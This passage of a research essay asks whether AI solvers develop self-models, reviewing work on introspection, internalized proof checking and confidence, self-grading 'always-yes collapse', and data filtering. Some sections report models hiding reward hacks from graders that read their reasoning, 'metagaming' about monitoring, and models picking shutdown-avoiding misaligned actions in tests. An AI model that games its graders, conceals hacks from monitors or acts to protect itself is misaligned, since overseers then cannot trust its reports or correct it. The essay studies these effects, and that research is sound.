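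Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time with the best layer and strength, and never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Adding the same vectors didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. Lindsey also inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply, and the model normally said afterwards that the word was an accident. When he also added the word's vector to the model's earlier hidden states, it tended to say it had intended the word. Some models can thus use their earlier states to tell their own output from inserted text, which is one of the distinctions a solver needs to avoid the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.

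The base models that Lindsey tested could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses published versions of OLMo-3.1-32B to look for the training stage that changes this. The base version and the one trained on example replies often reported injections that hadn't happened. After preference training (DPO), false reports fell to almost zero, and the model still detected some real injections. Training on preference data about any one subject produced some of this ability, and removing any one subject didn't eliminate it, but shuffling which answers counted as preferred did.

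Assistant training may also hide the ability by teaching models to deny that they have thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma3-27B's hidden states that leads it to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false reports from 0 to 7.3 percent.

Lindsey and the follow-up study relied on another language model to grade the answers. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided this with a multiple-choice task. They kept the text fixed, injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens or at none, and looked only at the first token of the reply. Three small open models named the right position 44 to 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. These accuracy figures are favourable estimates because the task used only concepts that the models had located well in earlier trials.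 On trials with no injection, the models correctly answered "none" 63 to 89 percent of the time.

The researchers traced the reports to two small groups of components. One group influenced whether a model reported an injection, and the other influenced which position it named. When they redirected the second group's attention to another token, the models most often named that token's position instead.

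Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether such results show introspection. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its hidden states unaltered. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had told injections apart from normal trials, but they often reported these prompts as injections. The models couldn't tell the two apart even when "textual manipulation" was one of the options. So they might be detecting that something is unusual, whatever the cause.

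Singh and colleagues argue that even a perfect detector might not represent its own states. For example, a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the hidden states became too large, without representing those states as its own. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal anomaly counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't just translate that change directly into words.

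Much of this disagreement is about how much the word "introspection" should require. The root-finding routine monitors itself, stopping when its guesses settle, without representing a self. A model that detects an injection may be doing something similar. An injection leaves the text unchanged, so the model must be detecting it from its own internal state. That counts as self-monitoring, but the sceptics are right that it isn't evidence of a self-concept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that models detect an injection far more reliably than they identify the concept, which also suggests that the signal is fairly crude.

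Models are less able to control their hidden states than to report on them. Lindsey found that models copying a sentence represented an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", more strongly when told to think about it. Aoki and colleagues tested models that had to work out from a score what to change, and only 45 of 120 comparisons showed a statistically significant effect in the right direction.

### Solvers that never read about AI

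Task pressure alone is enough to produce competence information, because both a proper loss and a value estimate reward it directly. It can also produce self-monitoring, as the halting unit shows. The preference-training results also suggest this, since the ability to detect injections didn't depend on any particular subject in the preference data. But those models had already been trained on text about AI, and they needed that background to understand a question about "injected thoughts".

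All the evidence for a self-concept comes from models trained first on human writing and then as assistants. A solver trained only on synthetic problems, as AlphaGeometry was, can't learn from them that AI systems exist, but it can still learn which constructions tend to help it succeed. None of these experiments compared two solvers that differed only in whether their training data included text about AI, so they can't establish that such text is necessary for a self-concept.

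Some tasks might produce a self-concept even in an agent that had never read about AI. Suppose reinforcement learning trains an agent to keep a shared computer running smoothly, and the agent is one of the programs on that computer. If the agent shuts itself down, it earns no further reward, so training favours an agent that can tell its own program from the others and predict what happens when it stops. The agent would then represent itself as a particular thing in the world. A geometry problem doesn't create this pressure, because the solver isn't part of the problem.

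## Why do checking and control keep moving into the solver?

Developers can also put a self-model into a solver. They build an outside module, find that it works, and then train the solver to do the module's job. This is called *internalization*, and it has happened with error checking, calibration and compute budgeting.

Checking and control keep moving into the solver for two reasons. The first is that when an outside module's verdicts are used in training, the gradient updates that raise the solver's reward can also store information about the module in the solver's weights, even if no one wants this. The second is that one model is usually cheaper and simpler to run than two, though a designer who is willing to pay for the second model can ignore this.

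### DeepSeekMath-V2

In November 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which no kernel can check. Rewarding right final answers doesn't solve the problem, because a right answer can follow from bad reasoning and many theorems have no final answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) therefore began with a verifier outside the solver.

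They collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. Complete and rigorous proofs scored 1, those with minor errors or gaps scored 0.5, and those with a fatal flaw scored 0. They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model, the verifier, to read a problem and a proof, list the faults and predict the score. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the verifier's prediction.

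This reward had a loophole, because a verifier that gave a bad proof the right score earned the full reward even if it had invented the faults it listed. Shao and colleagues closed it with a *meta-verifier*, a model trained on experts' grades to grade the verifier's criticism. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this grade, and the average grade on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The real improvement may be smaller, because they measured it with the same meta-verifier they had used in training.

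Next they trained the solver, using the verifier's score as its reward. When the solver had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. It could, however, fix flaws that the verifier pointed out. Although outside checking worked, Shao and colleagues responded by training the solver to check itself.

In this stage the solver wrote a proof, then an assessment in the verifier's format. Let s be the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the solver's own score, and m the grade for the written assessment. A response in the right format earned

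0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m.

With a perfect grade for the assessment (m = 1), the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Solver's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A solver that can't find a proof gets a higher reward for admitting this than for bluffing, but the reward formula doesn't train it to give probabilities. Suppose a proof has a 70 percent chance of deserving a score of 1 and otherwise deserves 0. Claiming 1 gets 70 percent of the assessment reward on average, while claiming 0.5 gets 50 percent, so the solver does best by claiming the proof is perfect. A user who wants to know how likely the proof is to be right still needs a calibration wrapper.

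The prompt also gives the solver its grader's marking scheme and a warning: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" Shao and colleagues aimed to make the model "explicitly aware of its reward function". The marking scheme is useful for finding errors. From the warning, the solver can also learn that somebody is watching it and can punish it. Proof checking doesn't need that information, which the solver could use to form a self-concept.

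The verifier and the solver merged over several rounds of training. The solver started each round from the verifier's weights, and from the second round the verifier started from a model that had learned both jobs. In the last two rounds, software also replaced the mathematicians in labeling new proofs. It ran the verifier many times on each proof, used further checks to confirm any reported faults, and took the lowest confirmed score as the label.

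In the final tests, a single model both wrote and checked the proofs. For each of the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, 4,096 analyses in total. Outside code kept the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses, and returned every pair to the model for revision. The process stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians who assessed the top-scoring proofs found that the model had solved five of six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90.

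One network can evidently both solve and check, but Shao and colleagues did not run the same search with a separate verifier, so we can't tell from their results whether sharing a network helps. The checking prompt contains a problem and a solution but no information about who wrote the solution, so a designer could give it to a second network without changing the rest of the search.

### Training a solver to state its confidence

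A reward for right answers alone gives a solver no reason to express doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that the solver would do the calibration wrapper's job. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the solver gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

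c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score for that answer. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is highest when the solver's stated confidence q equals p. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the solver also does best by picking the answer most likely to be right. At p = 0.7, the solver averages 0.49 if it reports its confidence honestly and 0.40 if it claims certainty.

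Log loss, which is also proper, would not work here. An honest 50 percent guess would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The solver could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of zero, which earns 0.

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. HotpotQA questions require facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers removed at least one necessary paragraph from two-thirds of them. For comparison, they trained solvers for accuracy alone and added a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict which answers were right. The RLCR solvers were almost as accurate as those trained for accuracy alone, scoring 62.1 percent against 63.0 percent on HotpotQA and 72.7 percent against 72.9 percent in mathematics.

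| Source of the confidence score | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary training, answer's word probabilities | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary training, outside classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| RLCR after a warm-up on 500 examples | – | – | 0.78 | 0.08 |

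RLCR works far better than asking an ordinarily trained solver how confident it is, but its lead over outside modules is less clear. In mathematics, plain RLCR only matches the classifier's calibration and is much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The version with a warm-up catches up, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8 percent, against 52.5 percent for the ordinarily trained solver. On HotpotQA, word probabilities gave the best ranking. Platt scaling could probably have removed most of their calibration error without changing that ranking, but the comparison didn't include a rescaled score.

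The best argument for RLCR is its performance on unfamiliar questions. On six other question sets, the solver trained on HotpotQA had an AUROC of 0.68 and an ECE of 0.21, while two versions of the outside classifier had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.60 and ECEs of 0.24 and 0.33. Without its written analysis, RLCR's ECE on these sets rose to 0.26, so some of its lead came from the analysis, which an outside wrapper could also write. Damani and colleagues object to the classifier mainly because it requires training and running two large models.

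### Training a solver to check its answers

*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces *RISE*, a training method that similarly moves error checking into the solver. The solver answers mathematics problems, and a simple program scores each answer against the known one. In a new prompt, the solver then sees some of its own solutions and predicts their scores. The program rewards a correct prediction just as it rewards a correct answer, and both rewards update the same weights. The main experiments used one checking task for every eight problems.

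Liu and colleagues compared RISE with ordinary training on five sets of mathematics problems. The last column below gives the accuracy a RISE model would have had by calling every answer wrong, assuming it always used the required answer format.

| Parameters | Problems solved, ordinary | Problems solved, RISE | Checks right, ordinary | Checks right, RISE | Checks right if always "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
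| 1.5 billion | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7 billion | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% | 57.1% |

The smallest model could have made the jump from 26.8 to 74.5 percent just by learning that it is usually wrong. That would remove its overconfidence without helping it find particular errors, and the calibration wrapper that gives every answer the same probability has the same limitation. On some problem sets, though, the checks do help tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The smallest model solved 55 percent of the MATH problems and correctly judged 76 percent of its solutions, while giving every solution the same verdict would have been right at most 55 percent of the time.

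Better self-checking improved the answers only slightly. When the 7-billion-parameter model generated four answers and weighted the vote by its own checks, it was 1.9 percentage points more accurate than with a simple majority vote. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the gain was 0.2 points.

RISE also changed how the models reason when they aren't separately prompted to check their work. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the task is to find the smallest multiple of 30 written only with the digits 0 and 2. The ordinarily trained model answered 222 and checked only that it is divisible by 2 and 3. The RISE model answered 2220 and also checked that it ends in 0.

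The RISE models judged their own solutions more accurately than GPT-4o and a specialised outside verifier did. But neither of those verifiers had trained on the RISE models' solutions, and the program that scored the answers could have been used to train an outside verifier in the same way. When Liu and colleagues took the checking examples from an earlier model instead of the current one, checking accuracy dropped sharply but problem-solving hardly changed. A self-check, like a calibration wrapper, therefore has to be updated as the solver changes.

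### Letting the solver set its own thinking time

Compute budgeting has already moved into the model in commercial products. Developers who used earlier Claude models could set a token budget for reasoning. Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking* now calls such budgets "legacy". The model decides for each request whether and how long to reason before answering, and it can reason again after each tool result. OpenAI's plan to merge the models behind its GPT-5 router suggested the same shift.

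Developers still have two controls. They can set a hard cap on the total number of tokens in a response, which works like the outside clocks described earlier, and they can choose one of five effort levels, from "low" to "max". The effort level is only guidance, but the system writes it into the prompt, so the solver gets information about its budget that it would not get from a silent cut-off. Anthropic recommends adaptive thinking for work that mixes trivial and complex requests, because the right amount of reasoning changes from step to step. That is a claim about convenience, and the guide does not compare adaptive thinking with an outside controller.

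Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, show how a solver can learn to make this choice. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to begin each response with one of three words: NoThink, Short or Long. A right answer earns more in a brief mode if it really is brief:

| Tokens used for a right answer | Reward, NoThink | Reward, Short | Reward, Long |
|---|---|---|---|
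| 256 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 800 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This reward tends to produce a solver that always picks the same mode. A mode with a slight advantage gets chosen more often, so training reinforces it more often, until the solver stops choosing the others. In an earlier attempt with two modes, the model could also write "Short" and then reason for as long as before. Kassenaar and colleagues prevented both problems with outside controls during training. They counted a NoThink answer as wrong if it exceeded 1,024 tokens and a Short answer as wrong if it exceeded 3,000, and they adjusted the training signal to favour whichever modes the solver was using too little.

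On 500 competition problems, the trained solver used 41 percent fewer tokens than the original, and its accuracy fell from 79.6 percent to 78.2. It chose NoThink mostly for the easiest problems and Long for the hardest. Much of the saving came from training the model to be brief. Models trained to use a single mode would have needed about 27 percent more tokens to match the adaptive solver's accuracy, so being able to choose a mode saved roughly a fifth of the tokens.

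The solver needs some information about competence to choose well, but little of it may need to be about the solver itself. In Zhai and colleagues' work on outside controllers, the useful budget depended mostly on the problem. Kassenaar and colleagues didn't test whether an outside router could have chosen among the three modes equally well.

### Where the pressure comes from

In these experiments, ordinary training did not teach solvers to assess their own answers accurately. DeepSeek's solver still overrated its proofs after training against a capable verifier. In the RLCR study, solvers trained only for accuracy stated confidences that ranked their answers no better than chance. Solvers learned to report their reliability only after researchers added a reward for it. Their hidden states may have contained more information about their reliability than they reported, as probes have found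 in other models, but ordinary training didn't lead them to report it.

The main reasons for adding that reward were computing requirements, convenience and a shortage of judges. A second large model needs its own memory and computation. Shao and colleagues argue that self-checking matters most for research problems, where nobody has an answer key. None of these reasons requires the checker to share the solver's weights, since a copy of the trained model could check its work as a separate module. But once a developer has one model that can do both jobs, keeping a second looks wasteful.

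All three methods that trained self-assessment kept the standard of correctness outside the solver, which learned to apply the standard but couldn't change it. DeepSeek's solver had to agree with a separate verifier, RLCR used known answers, and RISE used a program that compared answers.

### When the solver sets its own grades

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) also moved the standard into the solver. The solver was Command R7B, a small language model from Cohere, and it was given prompts with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". Another language model had turned each prompt into a checklist. A judge marked each item yes or no, and the solver's reward was roughly the share of yeses. Dash and colleagues measured real progress with IFEval, a test of 541 prompts with requirements that simple programs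 can check.

When the solver was also the judge and training updated both roles together, its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this *always-yes collapse*, in which the judge approves almost everything, so the measured reward goes up as the responses get worse.

The arithmetic is simple. Let π(y) be the probability that the solver writes response y, and r(y) the judge's score for it. The average reward is the sum of π(y)r(y) over all responses. A small change in the weights changes this by about

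Σ Δπ(y) · r(y) + Σ π(y) · Δr(y).

The sum with Δπ measures a shift towards responses that the judge already scores highly. The sum with Δr measures higher scores for the same responses, and it is zero if the judge is a separate model. If the solver and judge share weights, training can increase either sum, and the reward does not favour better responses over more lenient grading. Suppose a solver meets half the items on its checklists, so an accurate judge gives it 0.5. If the judge also starts approving 80 percent of the unmet items, the reward rises to 0.9 without any improvement in the responses.

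Gradient ascent finds the easier way to raise a score. The solver also tends to miss the kinds of mistakes it makes. None of this requires the solver to have a self-concept or an intention to deceive.

Another of their experiments helps separate these causes. With the original model as a fixed outside judge, the solver's IFEval score was 73.8 percent after 200 steps, almost unchanged from the start. A judge with the same blind spots as the solver was too weak to improve it, but didn't make it collapse. The collapse seems to happen only when the judge changes along with the solver.

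Dash and colleagues stabilised self-grading with three additions:

- The judge votes several times on each item, which reduces noise in the reward.
- The model also trains as a judge, on examples with known labels and on recent responses where its votes largely agreed.
- A penalty lowers the judge's tendency to vote yes on disputed items in responses that failed at least one requirement.

With three votes per item and only the labelled examples for judge training, the solver reached 74.8 percent after 100 steps. A weaker penalty raised this to 75.6 percent, recent responses to 76.3 percent, and eight votes instead of three to 77.0 percent, about 3 points above the starting score. Separate judges with 20 and 120 billion parameters produced scores of 82.4 and 84.0 percent after 200 steps, and 84.2 and 85.0 percent after 500. Those runs were longer and the judges much larger, so the gap can't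 be attributed to self-grading alone. Training the judge on labelled examples also restores part of the separation between solving and judging, because the solver can't alter the known labels.

### What an outside judge teaches the solver

A separate judge prevents the solver from changing its own grades, but the judge's verdicts still shape the solver if they are used in training. Suppose a solver can attempt a problem properly and succeed 30 percent of the time, or use a shortcut that never solves the problem but that the judge accepts 50 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning on those verdicts favours the shortcut. The trained solver's weights then contain information about what this judge misses, even if nothing in the solver represents a judge.

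If the judge reads the solver's reasoning, the solver can also learn what to leave out of it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run in which the grading covered the model's written reasoning. The run didn't feed into any product. During training, words associated with *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in the scoring) became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common.

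The model failed to mention 11.2 percent of its hacks at the start and 36.4 percent by the end. If hacks became more common at the same rate as those features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that grading the reasoning caused the model to mention a smaller share of its hacks.

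Training a solver on the verdicts of an outside verifier that reads its reasoning can make the verifier less useful. Before this training, the reasoning may reveal errors and shortcuts that don't show in the final answer. Afterwards, reasoning that shows no shortcut may mean that the solver took none or that training removed the mention of one. The same concern applies to a probe on hidden states if its verdicts are used in training. Using verdicts only to filter a frozen solver's answers avoids this problem because the solver's weights don't change.

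Some models also reason explicitly about how they will be graded or monitored. OpenAI calls this "metagaming" and has seen it increase in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

How much a solver gains from learning about its judge depends on the judge. Lean's kernel accepts a proof only if it follows from the axioms, so a solver trained against it can learn little about the kernel beyond logic itself. A judge with particular tastes and blind spots rewards a solver for predicting them. If the verdict also depends on which parts of the output the judge can see, the solver may gain from representing what somebody reads and what happens as a result. It would then be modelling its own outputs and their effects on the world, a link that Byrnes's oracle was supposed to lack.

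## How could the separation be kept, and how would anyone test it?

A designer can block most of the ways a solver picks up a self-model with barriers. These barriers cover different kinds of self-knowledge, and most of them do not affect self-monitoring.

| Barrier | What it could block | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the solver before attaching the modules | Any new self-model in the weights | Whatever earlier training put there |
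| Sharing no weights | Competence information and self-concepts from the modules' own training | What the solver learns by itself |
| Keeping verdicts out of the training loss | Competence information from the checker, and knowledge of the checker | Competence information and self-monitoring that the task itself rewards |
| Training only on synthetic problems | Self-concept | Competence information and self-monitoring |
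| Removing text about AI | Part of the self-concept | Competence information and self-monitoring |
| Unlearning | Any kind that researchers can locate, at least for a time | Related knowledge that helps to rebuild it |

A frozen solver can still read about budgets and rejections in its context. DeepSeek's solver started each round of training from the verifier's weights. Keeping the weights separate prevents this, but a solver can still learn about a separate verifier if the verdicts are part of its training loss. Keeping all verdicts out would mean giving up training like AlphaProof's main stage, which used only verified attempts. One compromise is to train on a formal kernel's verdicts, which reveal little beyond what is logically valid, and to use learned judges only for filtering finished answers.

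Training only on synthetic problems restricts the solver to what its designers can generate. Removing text about AI from a general training set is milder and keeps other subjects. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. None of these methods offers the proof that Byrnes hoped to get from flagged variables.

### How much a million verdicts can reveal

An accept-or-reject verdict has two possible values, so it can carry at most one bit of information. A million verdicts used in training can therefore carry up to a million bits about the checker and the solver's record of success, which is 125 kilobytes, or roughly 20,000 words of plain text.

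This is an upper limit and not an estimate. A verdict carries a full bit only if both outcomes are equally likely. If the checker accepts a fraction p of the answers, the average is at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0.47 bits when p is 10 percent and 0.08 bits when p is 1 percent. A million verdicts on very hard problems might then carry at most 81,000 bits. Many of those bits would concern the problems. Anyone who knows logic could in principle predict Lean's verdict on a given proof, so the verdict reveals nothing special about Lean. Verdicts on similar answers also repeat one another, and gradient descent averages many of them into each small change in the weights.

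A small leak can still matter, since ten bits are enough to pick out one blind spot among 1,024. Freezing a solver's weights doesn't fully prevent leaks, because a designer who tests 1,024 frozen solvers against a checker and keeps the best one still passes on up to ten bits about the checker.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) give a real example in *Introducing talkie*. Talkie is a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on English text from before 1931. To make it better at following instructions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies and trained it on the judgments. The judge only chose between replies, but its choices were enough to pass on a style. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters came out of this stage "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists common on the modern web.

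### Removing a subject from the training data

The best evidence that filtering training data can keep a model ignorant comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter removed the 8 to 9 percent of documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological weapons. On one type of test, which scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated subjects.

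The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing subject from 300 million tokens of text about it, more than ten times as much text as models protected by later training could withstand. But they answered well when the prompt included the relevant facts. A solver trained without text about AI might likewise use a description of itself in a prompt, so its designer has to control the prompts as well.

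O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. A self-concept may combine both. Facts about AI companies appear in a limited set of documents, but people write "I" in nearly every kind of text, and a network could learn from any of it how speakers affect listeners.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, removed text about AI from a model's training data. Their keyword list flagged 9.30 percent of the data for the main training stage and 7.88 percent for a shorter final stage. They replaced the flagged documents with other text to keep the total at 550 billion tokens. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and offered it two actions, one of which was misaligned, for example because it protected the model from shutdown. On questions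 based on articles about AI safety, the model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, and the model trained on filtered data chose it 31 percent of the time. On questions based on textbooks, the figures were 40 and 22 percent. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the unfiltered data reduced the rates more than filtering did, to 9 and 6 percent.

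These results show that text about AI affects how a model acts when a prompt casts it as an AI, but not that the filter prevented a self-concept. The filter was designed to leave basic knowledge of AI in place, and the prompt then connected that knowledge to the model by addressing it as an AI.

The example conversations that teach a model to act as an assistant may matter more than the much larger collections used to train the base model. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted phrases in the training data of two families of small open models. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the 383-billion-token collection used to train the Pythia models. It occurs about 0.3 times per billion tokens in a collection close to the one used to train the OLMo 2 base model, but at least 2,400 times per billion in OLMo 2's example conversations.

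The models' output follows the same pattern. Of 42,500 continuations by a Pythia model, only 62 contained a first-person statement by an AI, all apparently by accident. The OLMo 2 base model often mentioned AI systems in the third person, but it produced only about 6 first-person statements as an AI for every 100 such mentions. After assistant training, it produced 195 per 100. Leaving out the assistant-training conversations might therefore do more to prevent a self-concept than filtering the main training text. However, the models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and a solver could have a self-concept that it never puts into words.

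### Why unlearning is weaker

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping the rest of biology. They filtered either single tokens or whole documents from the training data. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. After document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation.

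They compared this with an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's hidden states on medical text. The unlearned model at first predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models, but it caught up with an ordinary model after retraining on 13 times fewer tokens than the token-filtered model needed. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) argues that current methods delete a fact but leave the related knowledge that supports it, which is a likely reason for the quick recovery.

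A cleaner comparison comes from chess, where a player whose king is under attack (in check) must answer the threat at once. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained some chess models without practice at replying to check, and removed the skill from others that had learned it. The models that had never practised needed 5 to 20 times more tokens to acquire the skill than the unlearned models needed to regain it. Within 12 steps of training only on other positions, some of the unlearned models again strongly preferred legal replies to moves that left the king in danger, while the models that had never practised barely changed.

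If a self-concept behaves like these skills, a designer should keep it out from the start, because a solver that has unlearned it could regain it during training on something else.

### Working out what the data leave out

A filter can remove every statement of a fact and still leave enough evidence for a model to infer it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no document identified City 50337. Across five such unnamed cities, the model gave the correct name 56 percent of the time, without writing out any reasoning. In another experiment, models fine-tuned only on the inputs and outputs of simple functions could often write down the functions.

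GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task used to test both. But the researchers built these datasets around a few simple facts, with about 5,000 examples for each city, and performance was poor on more complex patterns. They thought 2024 models were unlikely to make safety-relevant inferences this way. Models have since become much stronger, so that judgment is less reassuring now.

Marosi and Antal tested the same problem without building clues into the data. They trained chess models only on games in which nobody ever gave check, then showed them the first check in new games. Among the legal replies, these models ranked the human player's move highest in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for fully trained models. They were worse at recognising which replies were legal. In pairs of positions where the same two moves swapped between legal and illegal, the largest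 of these models preferred the legal move in both positions for 78 percent of pairs, compared with at least 93 percent for fully trained models.

The missing skill also took little training data to add. When Marosi and Antal restored the training signal for responding to check, models that had never received it reached a set level with less than 1 percent of the tokens that a new model needed, or 3 to 7.5 percent including a warm-up period. A scrambled rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the true one, so the models had not simply become faster at learning everything. Models that were better at the rest of chess needed less data to learn the skill.

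A general solver trained without text about AI would still learn about machines, employees and employers from other text. It might need very few documents to combine these ideas into a self-concept.

Real filters also miss some of the text they should remove. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, although Levine and colleagues tried to exclude everything written after 1930. Such facts can get in through misdated documents or old books with modern introductions.

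### How tests can miss a self-model

The simplest test is to ask the solver what it is, who uses it and whether somebody is testing it. Existing tests often measure several things at once. *AwarenessBench* (2026) counts knowing the limits of one's knowledge as self-awareness, but a solver needs only information about its competence to know those limits. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) criticises studies of situational awareness for mixing calibration, memorisation and consistent behaviour with true self-modelling.

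A solver may also have learned to give reassuring answers. Šekrst asked the finished OLMo 2 assistant whether it was conscious, and it said no in 23 of 25 replies. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes in 19 of 25. When asked for a diary entry as itself, it nearly always described a human day. Since these answers depend on the wording, if a solver denied knowing that it is a program, that would be weak evidence that it didn't know. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) points out that such a denial may only show that the solver was trained to deny it.

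A solver that can write only Lean proofs will fail every question about itself, whatever its hidden states contain. Even when a solver can express an answer and fails because it lacks the ability being tested, the failure is little evidence of how close it is to success. Marosi and Antal found that among models that scored near the bottom on a withheld skill, the score correctly predicted which of two models would need more data to learn the skill only 53 percent of the time.

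Researchers can look inside the solver instead. They can test whether a probe on the solver's hidden states predicts facts about the solver better than a probe on a peer model's hidden states does. Ashuach and colleagues ran this kind of test for answer correctness, on questions where the models disagreed. If both probes do equally well, the solver may still have a self-concept, because both models may have the same one, perhaps from the same assistant conversations. A model trained behind the barriers is a better peer for this comparison.

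Probes can also give false positives. Rathi and Radford's filtered models had learned almost no medicine, yet a probe on their hidden states distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as a probe on an unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford suggest that the probe detects whether the text is of a familiar kind.

A third test changes facts that should matter only to a solver with a self-concept. Suppose the solver runs on machine 12. One prompt gives it a theorem and says that the laboratory will erase machine 12 if the proof succeeds. A second prompt is identical but names machine 13. A solver with no model of itself should succeed equally often on both. Because its answers vary even when nothing relevant changes, researchers should compare any difference with the effect of an equally irrelevant change, such as the colour of the machine.

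A solver that has a model of itself could still give unchanged answers for several reasons. It may lack information about which machine it is running on, or have that information but no preference about being erased. Training may have taught it to ignore such notes. It may also react only rarely. If 1,000 pairs of prompts produce no reaction, the researchers can be 95 percent confident only that the reaction rate is below 0.3 percent. A solver that reacts to one problem in 10,000 would show no reaction in this test 90 percent of the time.

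### An experiment with matched solvers

Tice and colleagues trained models that differ mainly in how much they read about AI, but they measured the models' choices, not their self-knowledge. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design but trained on text from the web. The two models' training texts differ in almost every subject, so comparing the models couldn't isolate the effect of text about AI.

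A decisive experiment could start with six language models of 6.9 billion parameters, three trained on ordinary text and three on the same text with documents about AI replaced. Training them would take about 120,000 hours on an H100 chip, based on Tice and colleagues' rate of about 20,000 per model. Researchers would then make four copies of each model and train all 24 to write proofs. Two of each model's four copies would also train on assistant conversations. In each pair, one copy's proof training would include a learned judge's verdicts in the loss, and the other's would use only worked proofs.

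To measure the leak, the researchers would give the judge a secret flaw that makes it accept any proof containing one particular harmless label, chosen at random from 1,024. If solvers trained on the judge's verdicts began to favour that label, they would have picked up as much as ten bits of information about the judge. Solvers not trained on its verdicts should use that label no more often than the rest.

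The 24 solvers would then take all three tests for a self-model, along with an extra solver that the researchers had taught about its name, its machine and its users. If the tests failed to detect a self-model in the extra solver, a negative result for the others would not show that they lacked one. The researchers should also compare solvers with equal ability on neutral text, as Marosi and Antal did, because a weak solver can seem to lack a self-model just by doing badly on the tests.

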